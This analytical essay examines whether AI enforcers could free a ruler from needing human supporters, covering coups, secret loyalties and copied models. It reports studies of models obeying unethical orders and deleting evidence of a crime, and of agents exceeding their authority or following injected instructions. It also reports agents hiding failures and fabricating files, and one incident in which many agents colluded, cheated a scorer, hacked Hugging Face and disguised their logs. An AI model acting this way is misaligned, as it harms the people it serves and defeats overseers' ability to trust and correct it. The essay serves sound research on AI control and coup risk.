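Several writers expect that a ruler with advanced AI could do without men who are willing to shoot. Their argument has five premises:

1. Ruling a country takes a large amount of enforcement and administrative work.
2. Until now, only people could do this work.
3. People have interests and consciences, so a ruler has to pay or persuade them, and they may defect anyway.
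4. AI systems will be able to do the work instead.
5. A developer can make one AI system loyal to a ruler, then copy that loyalty along with the rest of the system.

The conclusion is that the ruler would no longer need a winning coalition.

The first three premises describe the past, and the history of coups and mutinies supports them. The other two are forecasts. The conclusion also requires AI to do *all* the work a ruler can't do without, which the premises don't establish. If AI did nearly all of it, the few people who did the rest would be his coalition.

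### From succession to copying

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks how long a totalitarian state, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could last. He notes that Hitler's regime lost a war after less than thirteen years, and that China relaxed after Mao's death, when Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives (a passage first posted on Econlib in 2005). Such states may be short-lived by nature, or their rulers may simply not have learned how to prolong them. Caplan thinks that "succession is the key to longevity", because a regime needs new leaders who still believe in it, and contact with freer countries demoralises them.

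A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quoted his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more, though he admits the figure involves guesswork. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he fears countries might unite under such a government to deal with dangers like climate change or new biological threats.

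Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could solve the succession problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They claim that it would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed description of someone's values, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years. Children never absorb their parents' beliefs exactly, but a computer can copy a file without error and check the copies against one another. (Shulman had explored a related idea in 2010, for software copies of human minds.)

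*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies. The sultans of Egypt similarly brought in new boys from abroad for each generation of mamluks, but they had to train every boy from the beginning, and the boys developed their own ambitions as they grew up.

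Past totalitarian regimes gave way to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Copies of a loyal AI would help a ruler prevent internal resistance and changes in values, but their loyalty alone would not stop a foreign army.

### What ties a government to its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what keeps an ordinary government tied to its people, more than on how long a regime lasts. It describes two ways the army, police and intelligence services constrain a government. The government can't badly mistreat these forces, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Their members can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both constraints because it leaves fewer people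 who could turn against the government or refuse its orders. AI surveillance might also let the government stop protests before they grew large enough to test the forces' loyalty.

The paper also applies the argument to money, which obedient soldiers alone do not provide. States that needed taxpayers, skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work in an economy, a government could similarly live on taxes from AI profits. It would then no longer depend on ordinary taxpayers, though it might still depend on the people who owned the AI.

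In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone is plotting to take power. Each government automates because AI officials are cheaper and faster, and because rival states are doing the same. Over time, politicians come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens still vote, but in practice neither they nor their politicians make the important decisions. This outcome doesn't fit the five-premise argument well, because there a human ruler gains the power that his supporters lose, whereas here the ruler may lose power too.

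### Loyalty to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals directly with a human ruler. They worry about singular loyalty, an AI system's open disposition to put the orders of one person or a small group above law and institutions. (They also consider hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.) They don't expect AI to be loyal in this way by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law, especially in armies and governments. They give three scenarios in which that pressure fails:

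- **A company** builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions that break no law, which might include giving the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty.
- **A military** buys robots to replace its soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out his illegal orders.
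- **A government** under a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch. He demands that they give priority to his directives and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

Only the president deliberately seeks a workforce loyal to him. In the other two scenarios, the danger comes from an incomplete rule that nobody wrote with a coup in mind. Human enforcers also work under incomplete rules, but uncertainty often makes them cautious. When Helmut Hackenberg had no clear instructions from Berlin, for example, he did not use force in Leipzig. A robot with two conflicting rules might also stop and ask, but only if its training had taught it to.

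In the government scenario, officials use the traditional check of resigning, but it fails because the president has replacements ready. Mass resignations can paralyse a ministry that depends on its staff, but in an automated one they mainly remove the people most likely to object to the next order.

These scenarios are illustrations, not evidence that such things will happen, but the pressures behind them are familiar. A head of state has real legal authority, so asking machines to obey him sounds reasonable. It is hard to write down what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about the law. In wars and emergencies, governments tend to buy systems before checking them.

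### How much of an army would he have to automate?

A plotter might not need a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. In Madagascar in 2025, a single elite unit was enough to oust the president.

This fits Naunihal Singh's view that officers join whichever side they expect to win. In a coup, other units would not have to wonder whether a robot battalion would fight if it were known to obey its commander. Whoever controlled an AI adviser that many officers relied on could also have every copy tell them, at the same moment, that the coup had already succeeded.

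Robots could also stop a mutiny from spreading. In the earlier example with ten army units, the first unit's refusal to shoot leads the other nine to refuse in turn. If the ruler replaces the second unit with robots that never refuse, the first unit still refuses. But the third unit refuses only after seeing two refusals, and it now sees only one, so the mutiny spreads no further.

The result depends on which unit he replaces. If he replaces the tenth, the other nine all refuse and he has only the robots left. If he chooses at random, an average of 4.5 units refuse instead of ten. Real armies are not this orderly, and in a more discontented army the mutiny could spread past the replaced unit. Even so, automating a tenth of an army might reduce the danger of mutiny by much more than a tenth.

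In all these cases the ruler or plotter still needs human soldiers to obey or stay out of the way, though partial automation makes their cooperation easier to get.

### A coalition of one, and a coalition of none

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI performed the key functions of the state, it "would no longer be true" that a dictator had to rely on supporters. But later they write that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on "a much smaller coalition". The simplified selectorate model shows how much these two claims differ.

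In the earlier example with a budget of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000, keeping ten supporters loyal costs the ruler 10.1 in each period. If AI makes nine of them unnecessary, keeping the last one loyal still costs 10.0, because a challenger can offer his entire budget to whomever the ruler needs. Ten supporters would get 10 each, but a single supporter would get all 100. The ruler therefore has to pay the last supporter about ten times what he paid each of the original ten.

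| Supporters he needs (W) | People who could do the job (S) | Pay per supporter | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0 |

The ruler must pay his last supporter more if few other people could do the job. Suppose the ruler needs one engineer to keep his machines running, and only two people in the country know how. The engineer has an even chance of keeping his place under the next ruler, so his loyalty costs 18.2. If he is the only one who knows how, any ruler will need him, and he can demand the whole budget. Automation could easily have this effect, since many people can carry a rifle but perhaps very few can maintain the system that replaces soldiers.

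The cost of loyalty falls to zero only when the ruler needs nobody. The model's formula doesn't apply at W = 0, where it would give 10, because it compares what a supporter gains by staying with what he gains by leaving. With no supporters, the challenger has nobody to make an offer to. As AI takes over more of the work, the cost of loyalty therefore stays at about 10 or rises, then drops to zero when the last indispensable person is replaced, though the machines would still cost money.

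A smaller coalition also contains fewer people who might refuse an order on moral grounds, a benefit to the ruler that the model leaves out. Suppose each indispensable supporter has a 5 per cent chance of refusing a terrible order, whatever the others do, and any one refusal blocks it. With ten supporters the order goes ahead about 60 per cent of the time, and with one it goes ahead 95 per cent of the time. The ruler can also choose that one person for his lack of scruples. Shrinking the coalition could therefore remove most of the moral check on a ruler while leaving him just as exposed to a rival's offer.

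### The dangerous period before full automation

Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader could later replace even his loyal human supporters with AI. If the supporters expect this, however, his position weakens before the replacement strengthens it. In the selectorate model, supporters accept modest pay because they expect it to continue. If they think they have a one-in-ten chance of losing their jobs to machines in each period, whoever rules, they value future payments less, and the cost of paying ten supporters rises from 10.1 to about 19. If they are certain that this period is their last, the ruler's promises of future pay are worthless to them, and he has to match the challenger's full offer of 100.

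Sudduth's work on purges also supports this, since officers have the most reason to rebel when they are strong now but expect to be weaker later. A ruler who announced that robots would replace his generals would give them that reason. He would do better to automate quietly, or to start with enforcers too junior to organise a coup.

Supporters may not act in time, though. A general can welcome robots that replace conscripts because they strengthen his own command, without considering that he could be replaced too. If every ministry and army branch automates to keep up with its rivals, the ruler's supporters may never decide as a group whether to allow it.

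### Seizing power, keeping it and passing it on

AI enforcers could help someone take power, keep it, or make their rule outlast them, and each of these requires something different from the AI.

To carry out a coup, AI copies might have to obey for only a few days, and there need only be enough of them to make everyone else stand aside. Civilian work such as tax collection would not have to be automated first. This could matter most in established democracies. As Davidson and colleagues note, such countries rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obeyed one commander would remove this protection. There is less of it to remove in a poor country with weak institutions and frequent coups.

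Staying in power is harder, because a ruler needs the work of government done every day. Machines would have to watch and arrest people, collect revenue, repair one another, and keep the economy running if workers went on strike. But rulers could gain a lot. Of the 303 dictators whose fall Svolik could explain, 267 (88 per cent) lost power through a coup, an uprising or public pressure to democratise. Perfectly obedient enforcers might have saved many of them, though 88 per cent is an upper limit on the share they could have saved, because some of these rulers fell to civilian colleagues whom a ruler might still need.

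When a ruler died, an obedient AI workforce could serve his heir, but somebody would have to switch its loyalty from the dead ruler to the new one. Anyone able to do that might also be able to do it while the old ruler was alive. If he prevented this by making the AIs' loyalty impossible to change, they would have no living person to obey after his death. They could keep following his written wishes, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. But they would have to decide for themselves what those wishes meant in situations he had never imagined, so it is doubtful that a human would still be ruling.

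A saved snapshot of the model has a similar weakness, because fresh copies are as loyal as the original but contain no more knowledge. A regime with foreign rivals would eventually have to train a better model and make that one loyal too. Only a regime without serious rivals could safely keep the old version, so Caplan's worry about world government applies here too.

### Which premises are weakest?

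It is hard to dispute that ruling takes a great deal of work, or that people have done almost all of it until now. Human enforcers do have their own interests and consciences, but the argument can overstate how much these restrain rulers. Most of the policemen at Józefów did not refuse to shoot, although they could have. AI enforcers would therefore remove a check that has often failed, especially when the victims were an unpopular minority.

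Whether AI will be able to do the work is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues say the dangers they describe depend on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, when they published. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They estimate that if such AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. For physical work, they cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. A low hourly cost is of little use to a ruler until robots can do the physical work of enforcement, such as climbing stairs and making arrests. This premise is even harder to meet in the selectorate model, because one task that only people can do is enough to keep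 a coalition in existence.

The most doubtful premise is that a developer can set an AI system's loyalty once and then copy it. The parameters are easy to copy, but it is hard to know what disposition they contain. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not build their own power bases or challenge authority, but only "if successfully controlled". Davidson and colleagues think that a coup could succeed even with AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, though the success would last only until those systems took power for themselves. A ruler whose guards are all copies of one original therefore depends on having judged that original correctly.

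## Would the copies stay obedient, and would they fail together?

A ruler who wanted thousands of loyal AI enforcers would need one he could trust and a way to copy it that kept it trustworthy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how someone might do this with emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. A ruler could try much the same method with AI models, though testing whether a model was trustworthy would be far harder than copying it.

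### One tested mind, copied many times

Like an AI model, an emulation would be a file that its owner could copy, and every copy would start with the original's motives and loyalties. Shulman suggests putting some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and monitoring their software as it runs, to find out where their loyalties lie. The owner could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies of an emulation that passed. He would regularly replace them with fresh copies, before experience could change their values.

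The emulations would have to accept deletion, since one that valued its own survival would rather escape. Shulman thinks some people would be suitable to copy, perhaps because they care more about a shared cause than about themselves, or because they regard a copy made the night before as a continuation of their own life. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and he thinks such a group could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

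The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain. He argues that small groups share values far better than large ones, both in nature and in human organisations, so a firm is more united than a nation. Copies that do different jobs would also adapt to those jobs, and their values might change along with their skills. An owner could prevent this by using only short-lived copies of one original. But the original that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to combine what the copies learn.

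Hanson also doubts that shared values are enough, because people or copies who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. But he concedes that workers who do similar jobs would probably all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to work together.

That concession describes today's AI models fairly well, and Hanson's worry about drift applies to them less than to emulations. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A copy holds what it learns on a job only in the text it is working with, which it loses when the job ends. A ruler would therefore get Shulman's regular replacement with almost no extra effort. One general model can also do many jobs if it receives different instructions, so he would lose less by avoiding specialists.

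But an agent that works for days usually keeps notes, and a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes may pick up whatever led the predecessor astray. Testing is also harder than Shulman imagined, because the original he had in mind for copying was a person whom friends and colleagues had known for years, whereas developers learn a model's dispositions mainly by watching how it behaves in tests.

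### Will a model carry out a bad order?

In the clearest comparison so far, AI models obeyed unethical instructions much more often than people did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the results of ten die rolls. Each reported roll earned from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so lying paid. The agents were 975 other people, who earned more if they followed their instructions, and four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In a second experiment, the agents reported taxable income, and the tax went to the Red Cross.

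When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases. The models complied in about 60 per cent of cases in the tax experiment and about 95 per cent in the dice experiment. Differences in how principals wrote to machines did not explain the gap, because many people still refused instructions written for a machine and GPT-4 still complied with instructions written for a person.

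Köbis and colleagues also tried six ways of warning the models against dishonesty. A general reminder about fairness was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting. The ban worked best when they added it to the end of the principal's instructions, but a ruler who wanted the order carried out would be unlikely to include it.

People also asked for more dishonesty when they did not have to spell it out. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15 per cent chose full honesty when they set a machine's dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A ruler who tells a colonel to clear a square has to say, or at least hint, how much force he will accept. He might give an AI system only a goal, such as a month without protests, and never an order that anyone could refuse.

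The lies in these experiments were worth a few cents, and nobody supervised the human agents in person. In Milgram's first experiment, the experimenter supervised participants in person, and most obeyed. People may therefore refuse less often in an army than they did in these experiments. The AI models tested are also old by now.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested newer models in a situation closer to secret police work. In January 2026 he gave 16 models the job of monitoring employees' messages at a fictional company. One employee writes that he has found evidence of fraud and will report it to the authorities. He goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, then writes to a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI that he has dealt with the man "permanently" and orders it to delete the man's messages.

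Rivasseau ran the test ten times with each model. Seven models deleted messages every time, and five more did so in at least half the runs. The other four, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

It is hard to know how much to trust the four models that refused. When Rivasseau asked them whether they were in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 always said it was, and GPT-5.2 said so seven times out of ten. His question may have prompted those answers, but he can't rule out that the models had recognised the test from the start, or that their developers had trained them on similar stories.

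### When agents do what nobody ordered

A ruler also needs enforcers who don't do things he hasn't asked for, and agents are less reliable at this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and built 286 tasks from them. In one example, a woman asks an agent which emails she could delete, and it deletes some itself. The team ran each task with four models in various configurations, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5 per cent of its runs.

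Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted their principal before finishing went too far in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for those that did not. But a ruler who made millions of agents ask before acting would need people to answer them. Zhang and colleagues chose situations that had already caused trouble, so the rates in their tests do not describe everyday use. Most of the agents' excesses look more like an official's misplaced zeal than rebellion.

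Some agents also obey the wrong person. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 models negotiate on behalf of a simulated principal. When the other side's message contained a hidden instruction, the models followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An agent that does not reliably distinguish its principal's orders from anyone else's may be disloyal even if it never refuses an order.

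AI agents can hide failures from the people they work for, as nervous officials do, even though they have no careers to protect. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models tasks made difficult by obstacles such as an unavailable source. The agents typically guessed results or made up files, and did not report that they had failed. Telling them not to do this helped only a little. A likely cause is that training rewards answers that look successful.

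The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. They worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

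The agents acted much more uniformly than the overall share of 700 out of 1,200 suggests, because some of those that did not join were no longer running, or had not yet started, when the attack gathered pace. Of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period, over 90 per cent joined, though not all. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model.

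Shulman's and Hanson's predictions both fit parts of this episode. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks to get results that would help the others. This is close to what Shulman meant by a superorganism, except that the aim they shared was not their principal's. Replacing the copies would not have been enough to stop the group, because the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer went on to direct the work of hundreds of others.

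But the agents often coordinated badly, as Hanson would expect. They overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. The conditions were also unusual, because the agents were doing hacking tasks and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some circumstances. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would turn on a ruler, but much better evidence that agents can abandon their instructions together without anyone persuading each one.

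### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

Failures are correlated when many systems fail at once from the same cause. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a related problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each of the institutions that use it, yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would, because they all make the same mistakes.

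Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each refuses with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. The average number of refusals is 300, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5

so the actual number will nearly always be close to 300. Fewer than 250 will refuse only about once in 5,000 such orders.

Now suppose he gives the order to 1,000 identical copies that all judge it alike. With probability 0.7 none refuses, and with probability 0.3 all of them do. The average is still 300, but there will never actually be 300 refusals. Which force is more useful to him depends on how many enforcers the operation needs:

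| Enforcers needed | Chance of success with soldiers | Chance of success with copies |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 700 | about 52% | 70% |
| 751 | about 0.02% | 70% |

If the ruler can spare 350 men, soldiers are safer, because it hardly matters that some refuse. If he needs nearly everyone, he has almost no chance with soldiers and a good one with copies. But if the copies fail him, he has nobody left to carry out even a smaller operation or to protect him afterwards.

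Human soldiers don't decide independently either, because one refusal can set off others. A ruler can sometimes prevent this by hiding the first refusal, as the Chinese leadership did with General Xu's in 1989. Secrecy would not help with identical copies, because each would reach the same judgement without hearing that another had refused.

In Rivasseau's results, some models come close to this all-or-nothing pattern. The models refused in 34 per cent of the 160 runs, close to the 0.3 in the example. If every run had been an independent draw with a 34 per cent chance of refusal, only about one model in 70 would have responded the same way in all ten of its runs. In fact, 11 of the 16 models did. At the other extreme, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each obeyed in half of their runs.

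Copies can disagree because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each with different random settings. Depending on the model, the decision to comply, partly comply or refuse changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. Decisions varied much more on requests for copyrighted text, where the harm was debatable, than on requests about self-harm. If larger models behave similarly, identical copies are therefore most likely to make the same decision when an order is plainly acceptable or plainly terrible.

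Randomness in whether copies refuse an order helps a ruler more than it hinders him, because he can restart the ones that refuse. If each of 1,000 copies independently refuses 30 per cent of the time, about 300 will refuse at first, about 90 after one restart and about 27 after a second. He can't reset a soldier this way, because a soldier who has refused remembers the order and his reasons, and may tell his friends.

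A ruler could also try to avoid a mass refusal by buying models from several companies, but their mistakes may not be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found strong correlations between their errors (0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The models probably learned from much of the same internet text. Some of the answers may also have been in their training data, which would distort the comparison. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we should expect from independent ones. Even unrelated forecasters will make similar errors if some events surprise everyone.

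Models that agree about facts also won't necessarily agree about which orders to obey. In Rivasseau's test, some companies' models always obeyed and others never did, so a mixed force might well have split. Using a mixed force would protect a ruler from losing all his enforcers at once, but he would probably prefer to find the most obedient model and use only that.

### Rehearsing the order

The 30 per cent risk of a mass refusal applies if the ruler gives the order without testing it first. He can't ask his soldiers whether they would fire on a crowd without revealing what he has in mind, and they may lie to him. But he can test the order on one copy in private and then delete that copy, leaving the others with no record of the test. If the copy refuses, he can reword the order or have the model retrained.

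Changing the wording of an order may be enough to make a model obey it. GPT-4.1 obeyed in all ten runs of Rivasseau's final scenario, but it had refused in an earlier version that mentioned murder explicitly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never obeyed in the final version, but sometimes did when the evidence of violence was fainter, for instance without the word "bleeding". Unlike a soldier who can see the crowd in front of him, a copy may know only what the ruler chooses to tell it. The ruler could therefore describe a peaceful march as an armed attack, and test several descriptions until one worked.

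Suppose that a rehearsal reveals nine out of ten dispositions to refuse. Before the test, the chance of a mass refusal was 0.3. The chance that the model would refuse the real order and still pass is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, while a model that would obey always passes. After a successful test, the chance of a mass refusal is therefore

0.03/(0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 4 per cent

If the test catches only half of such dispositions, the result is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent. The quality of the test matters far more than the number of copies tested, because if all the copies judge alike, the ruler learns hardly more from questioning a thousand than from questioning one.

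Rehearsals could be a less reliable test of the copies' obedience than the ruler believes. A model may recognise a rehearsal and behave differently than it would in a real event. Retraining can then make the problem harder to see, because the model may learn to pass the test without learning to obey outside it. The real event may also differ from anything he rehearsed, as the Leipzig march differed from what the East German authorities had expected.

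Even so, testing orders beforehand gives a ruler an advantage over every earlier employer of guards. A model that would refuse an order on moral grounds will usually refuse it in the test too, so such a refusal is much less likely to surprise him. The remaining failures are more often ones he did not think to test for, like the conduct of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Who would check the guards?

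A ruler who takes power illegally has particular difficulty with such failures, because many of the engineers and officials best able to find them will oppose him. They can obstruct him if he keeps them, but if he dismisses them, he loses the people who could have told him that something was wrong with his guards.

Human guards check one another to some extent. Suppose ten of them learn of a plot, and each would independently report it with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If ten identical copies learn of it and all judge alike, the chance is 30 per cent, the same as with one. A second army of copies would therefore be little use for watching the first, so a ruler with AI enforcers could save the cost of rival forces but would lose the protection they gave him.

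The ruler could ask AI systems to inspect the others. Wijk and colleagues had to do this because they could not read over a thousand very long records themselves in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though some of the agents they were investigating were copies of that model. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying but said they might not have noticed if it had.

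The records were not entirely reliable, because about 7 per cent contained places where an agent had disguised what it was doing. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, a usurper who relied on his enforcers' logs could not be sure they were true.

Shulman proposed that two mistrustful states inspect each other using joint teams of copies from both sides, with each member having its own means of raising an alarm. A usurper could try something similar with models from different companies, provided the models did not share a flaw. But he would then depend on several companies instead of one, and any of them might have given its model a secret loyalty.

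The July incident ended because people outside the group of agents could still stop it. Many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. A plotter has the same protection before a coup, since other people can switch off a system that misbehaves. After the coup, if the same model runs his police, his communications and the power supply to its own computers, there may be nobody left who can switch it off. If the model turned out to have aims of its own, the coup would have put it in power instead of him.

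A careful usurper would therefore keep some people who understood the machines and could shut them down. He would have to trust them not to use that ability against him, and pay them enough that nobody else could bribe them.

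## Who would still have power over a ruler with AI enforcers?

Besides the people who could switch off his machines, a ruler with AI enforcers would need people to train the models, authorise their orders, run the computers, and make the chips and robots. Many of these people may live in other countries. He might no longer need soldiers, but he would still depend on this group, which might be much smaller. Some of its members could only withhold their work or supplies, while others could turn his enforcers against him, much as a palace guard could turn on a ruler.

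| Who | What they could withhold | How soon he would notice | Could they use his enforcers against him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who train the models | Better models, repairs to faulty ones | Months or years | Yes, through a secret loyalty |
| Key-holders, whose credentials authorise commands | Authorisation | At once | Yes |
| Operators of data centres and networks | Computing power, communications | Minutes or hours | Less easily, but they could disable them |
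| Makers of chips and robots | New machines, spare parts | Years | Only if they kept remote access |
| Foreign states | Anything their companies supply | Depends on the product | Only if those companies could |

### Passwords and spare parts

An AI enforcer needs a way to tell real orders from forged ones, usually a credential such as a password or a cryptographic key. Anyone who holds the credential can command the enforcer, even without a legal right to do so.

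In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's main computer network. The network kept running, but for 12 days nobody else could manage it. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail. He could not stop the police from arresting him, but an engineer who held the passwords to a robot police force might be able to prevent his own arrest.

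A ruler could keep the only key to the machines himself, but then nobody could give orders while he was ill, and he would still have to trust whoever built the system that checks it. He could instead give keys to five officials. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning against him. If any one of them can command the machines, the chance that at least one will try to seize them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If every order needs all five, a lone traitor can't seize the machines, but there is the same 23 per cent chance that someone will block the ruler's orders. If an order needs any three of the five, the chance that enough officials will turn against him to seize the machines or block his orders falls to about 0.1 per cent.

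That last figure applies only if the officials decide separately. Three officials who trust one another could plan a coup together, so the ruler would have to keep them apart or have them watch each other, much as earlier rulers did with rival guards.

Companies that make weapons usually have power that takes longer to work. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran, then stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran stripped some F-14s to repair others, smuggled in parts and made some of its own, and was still flying the planes decades later. A ban on chip sales would probably work similarly. It would stop a ruler from adding to his AI workforce, but the chips he already had would run for years.

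A supplier that stays connected to its machines can act much faster. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth several million dollars from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it went to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. A ruler who bought foreign robots would want to be sure that nobody could lock them this way, but the exporting country might insist on keeping that ability.

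Network operators can veto a single operation. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His refusal was more like a soldier's than an embargo is, because he objected to one particular use. But one man made that decision, and nothing guarantees that someone in his position will object to the right things.

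### Whose enforcers are they?

A developer might control a ruler's AI enforcers without his knowledge if they had a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their declared principal. Davidson and colleagues, in the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, compare such a system to a spy. They think the hidden principal would most likely be an executive of a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign state.

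An army might inspect its AI systems carefully and still miss disloyalty, because it could have begun years before the army bought them. If AI systems inside a company did most of the work of building their successors, one disloyal generation could make the next one disloyal too. The inspectors would also need to be about as skilled as the developer, so if one company were far ahead of the others, the army might have to ask that company to check its own work.

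In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that the deceptions developers could then train into AI systems were basic and easy to discover. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that researchers can now train secret loyalties into models whose parameters are public, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them. These demonstrations show that secret loyalties are technically possible, but not that anyone has trained one into a model in public use, or that one would go undetected in an inspection of the model's parameters and training data.

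The same paper mentions a leading model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users caught it searching for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should match its maker's views. If so, this suggests that a model can defer to a particular person without anyone having decided that it should.

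The person an AI secretly obeys does not need to run the company that built it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a system far more capable than any human, and suggests that a single engineer or a hacker might be able to take control of one. An employee could therefore overthrow the government of a state that had won a race to build the most powerful AI.

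The older checks on a ruler work because he knows about them. He avoids provoking a general, for example, because he knows what the general might do. A ruler who doesn't know that his machines are secretly loyal to somebody else has no reason to hold back, so he may behave as badly as one who is completely secure, until he is overthrown. If he suspects a secret loyalty, he may become more cautious, or he may arrest the developers. Neither reaction helps his subjects much, and the person the machines secretly obey may be no better than he is.

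### Capabilities that only a few insiders have

Developers could also gain power over a ruler by keeping their best systems for themselves, which Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access. A small group with AI much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design might be able to break into the state's machines without having planted anything in them beforehand, or secretly build weapons of its own.

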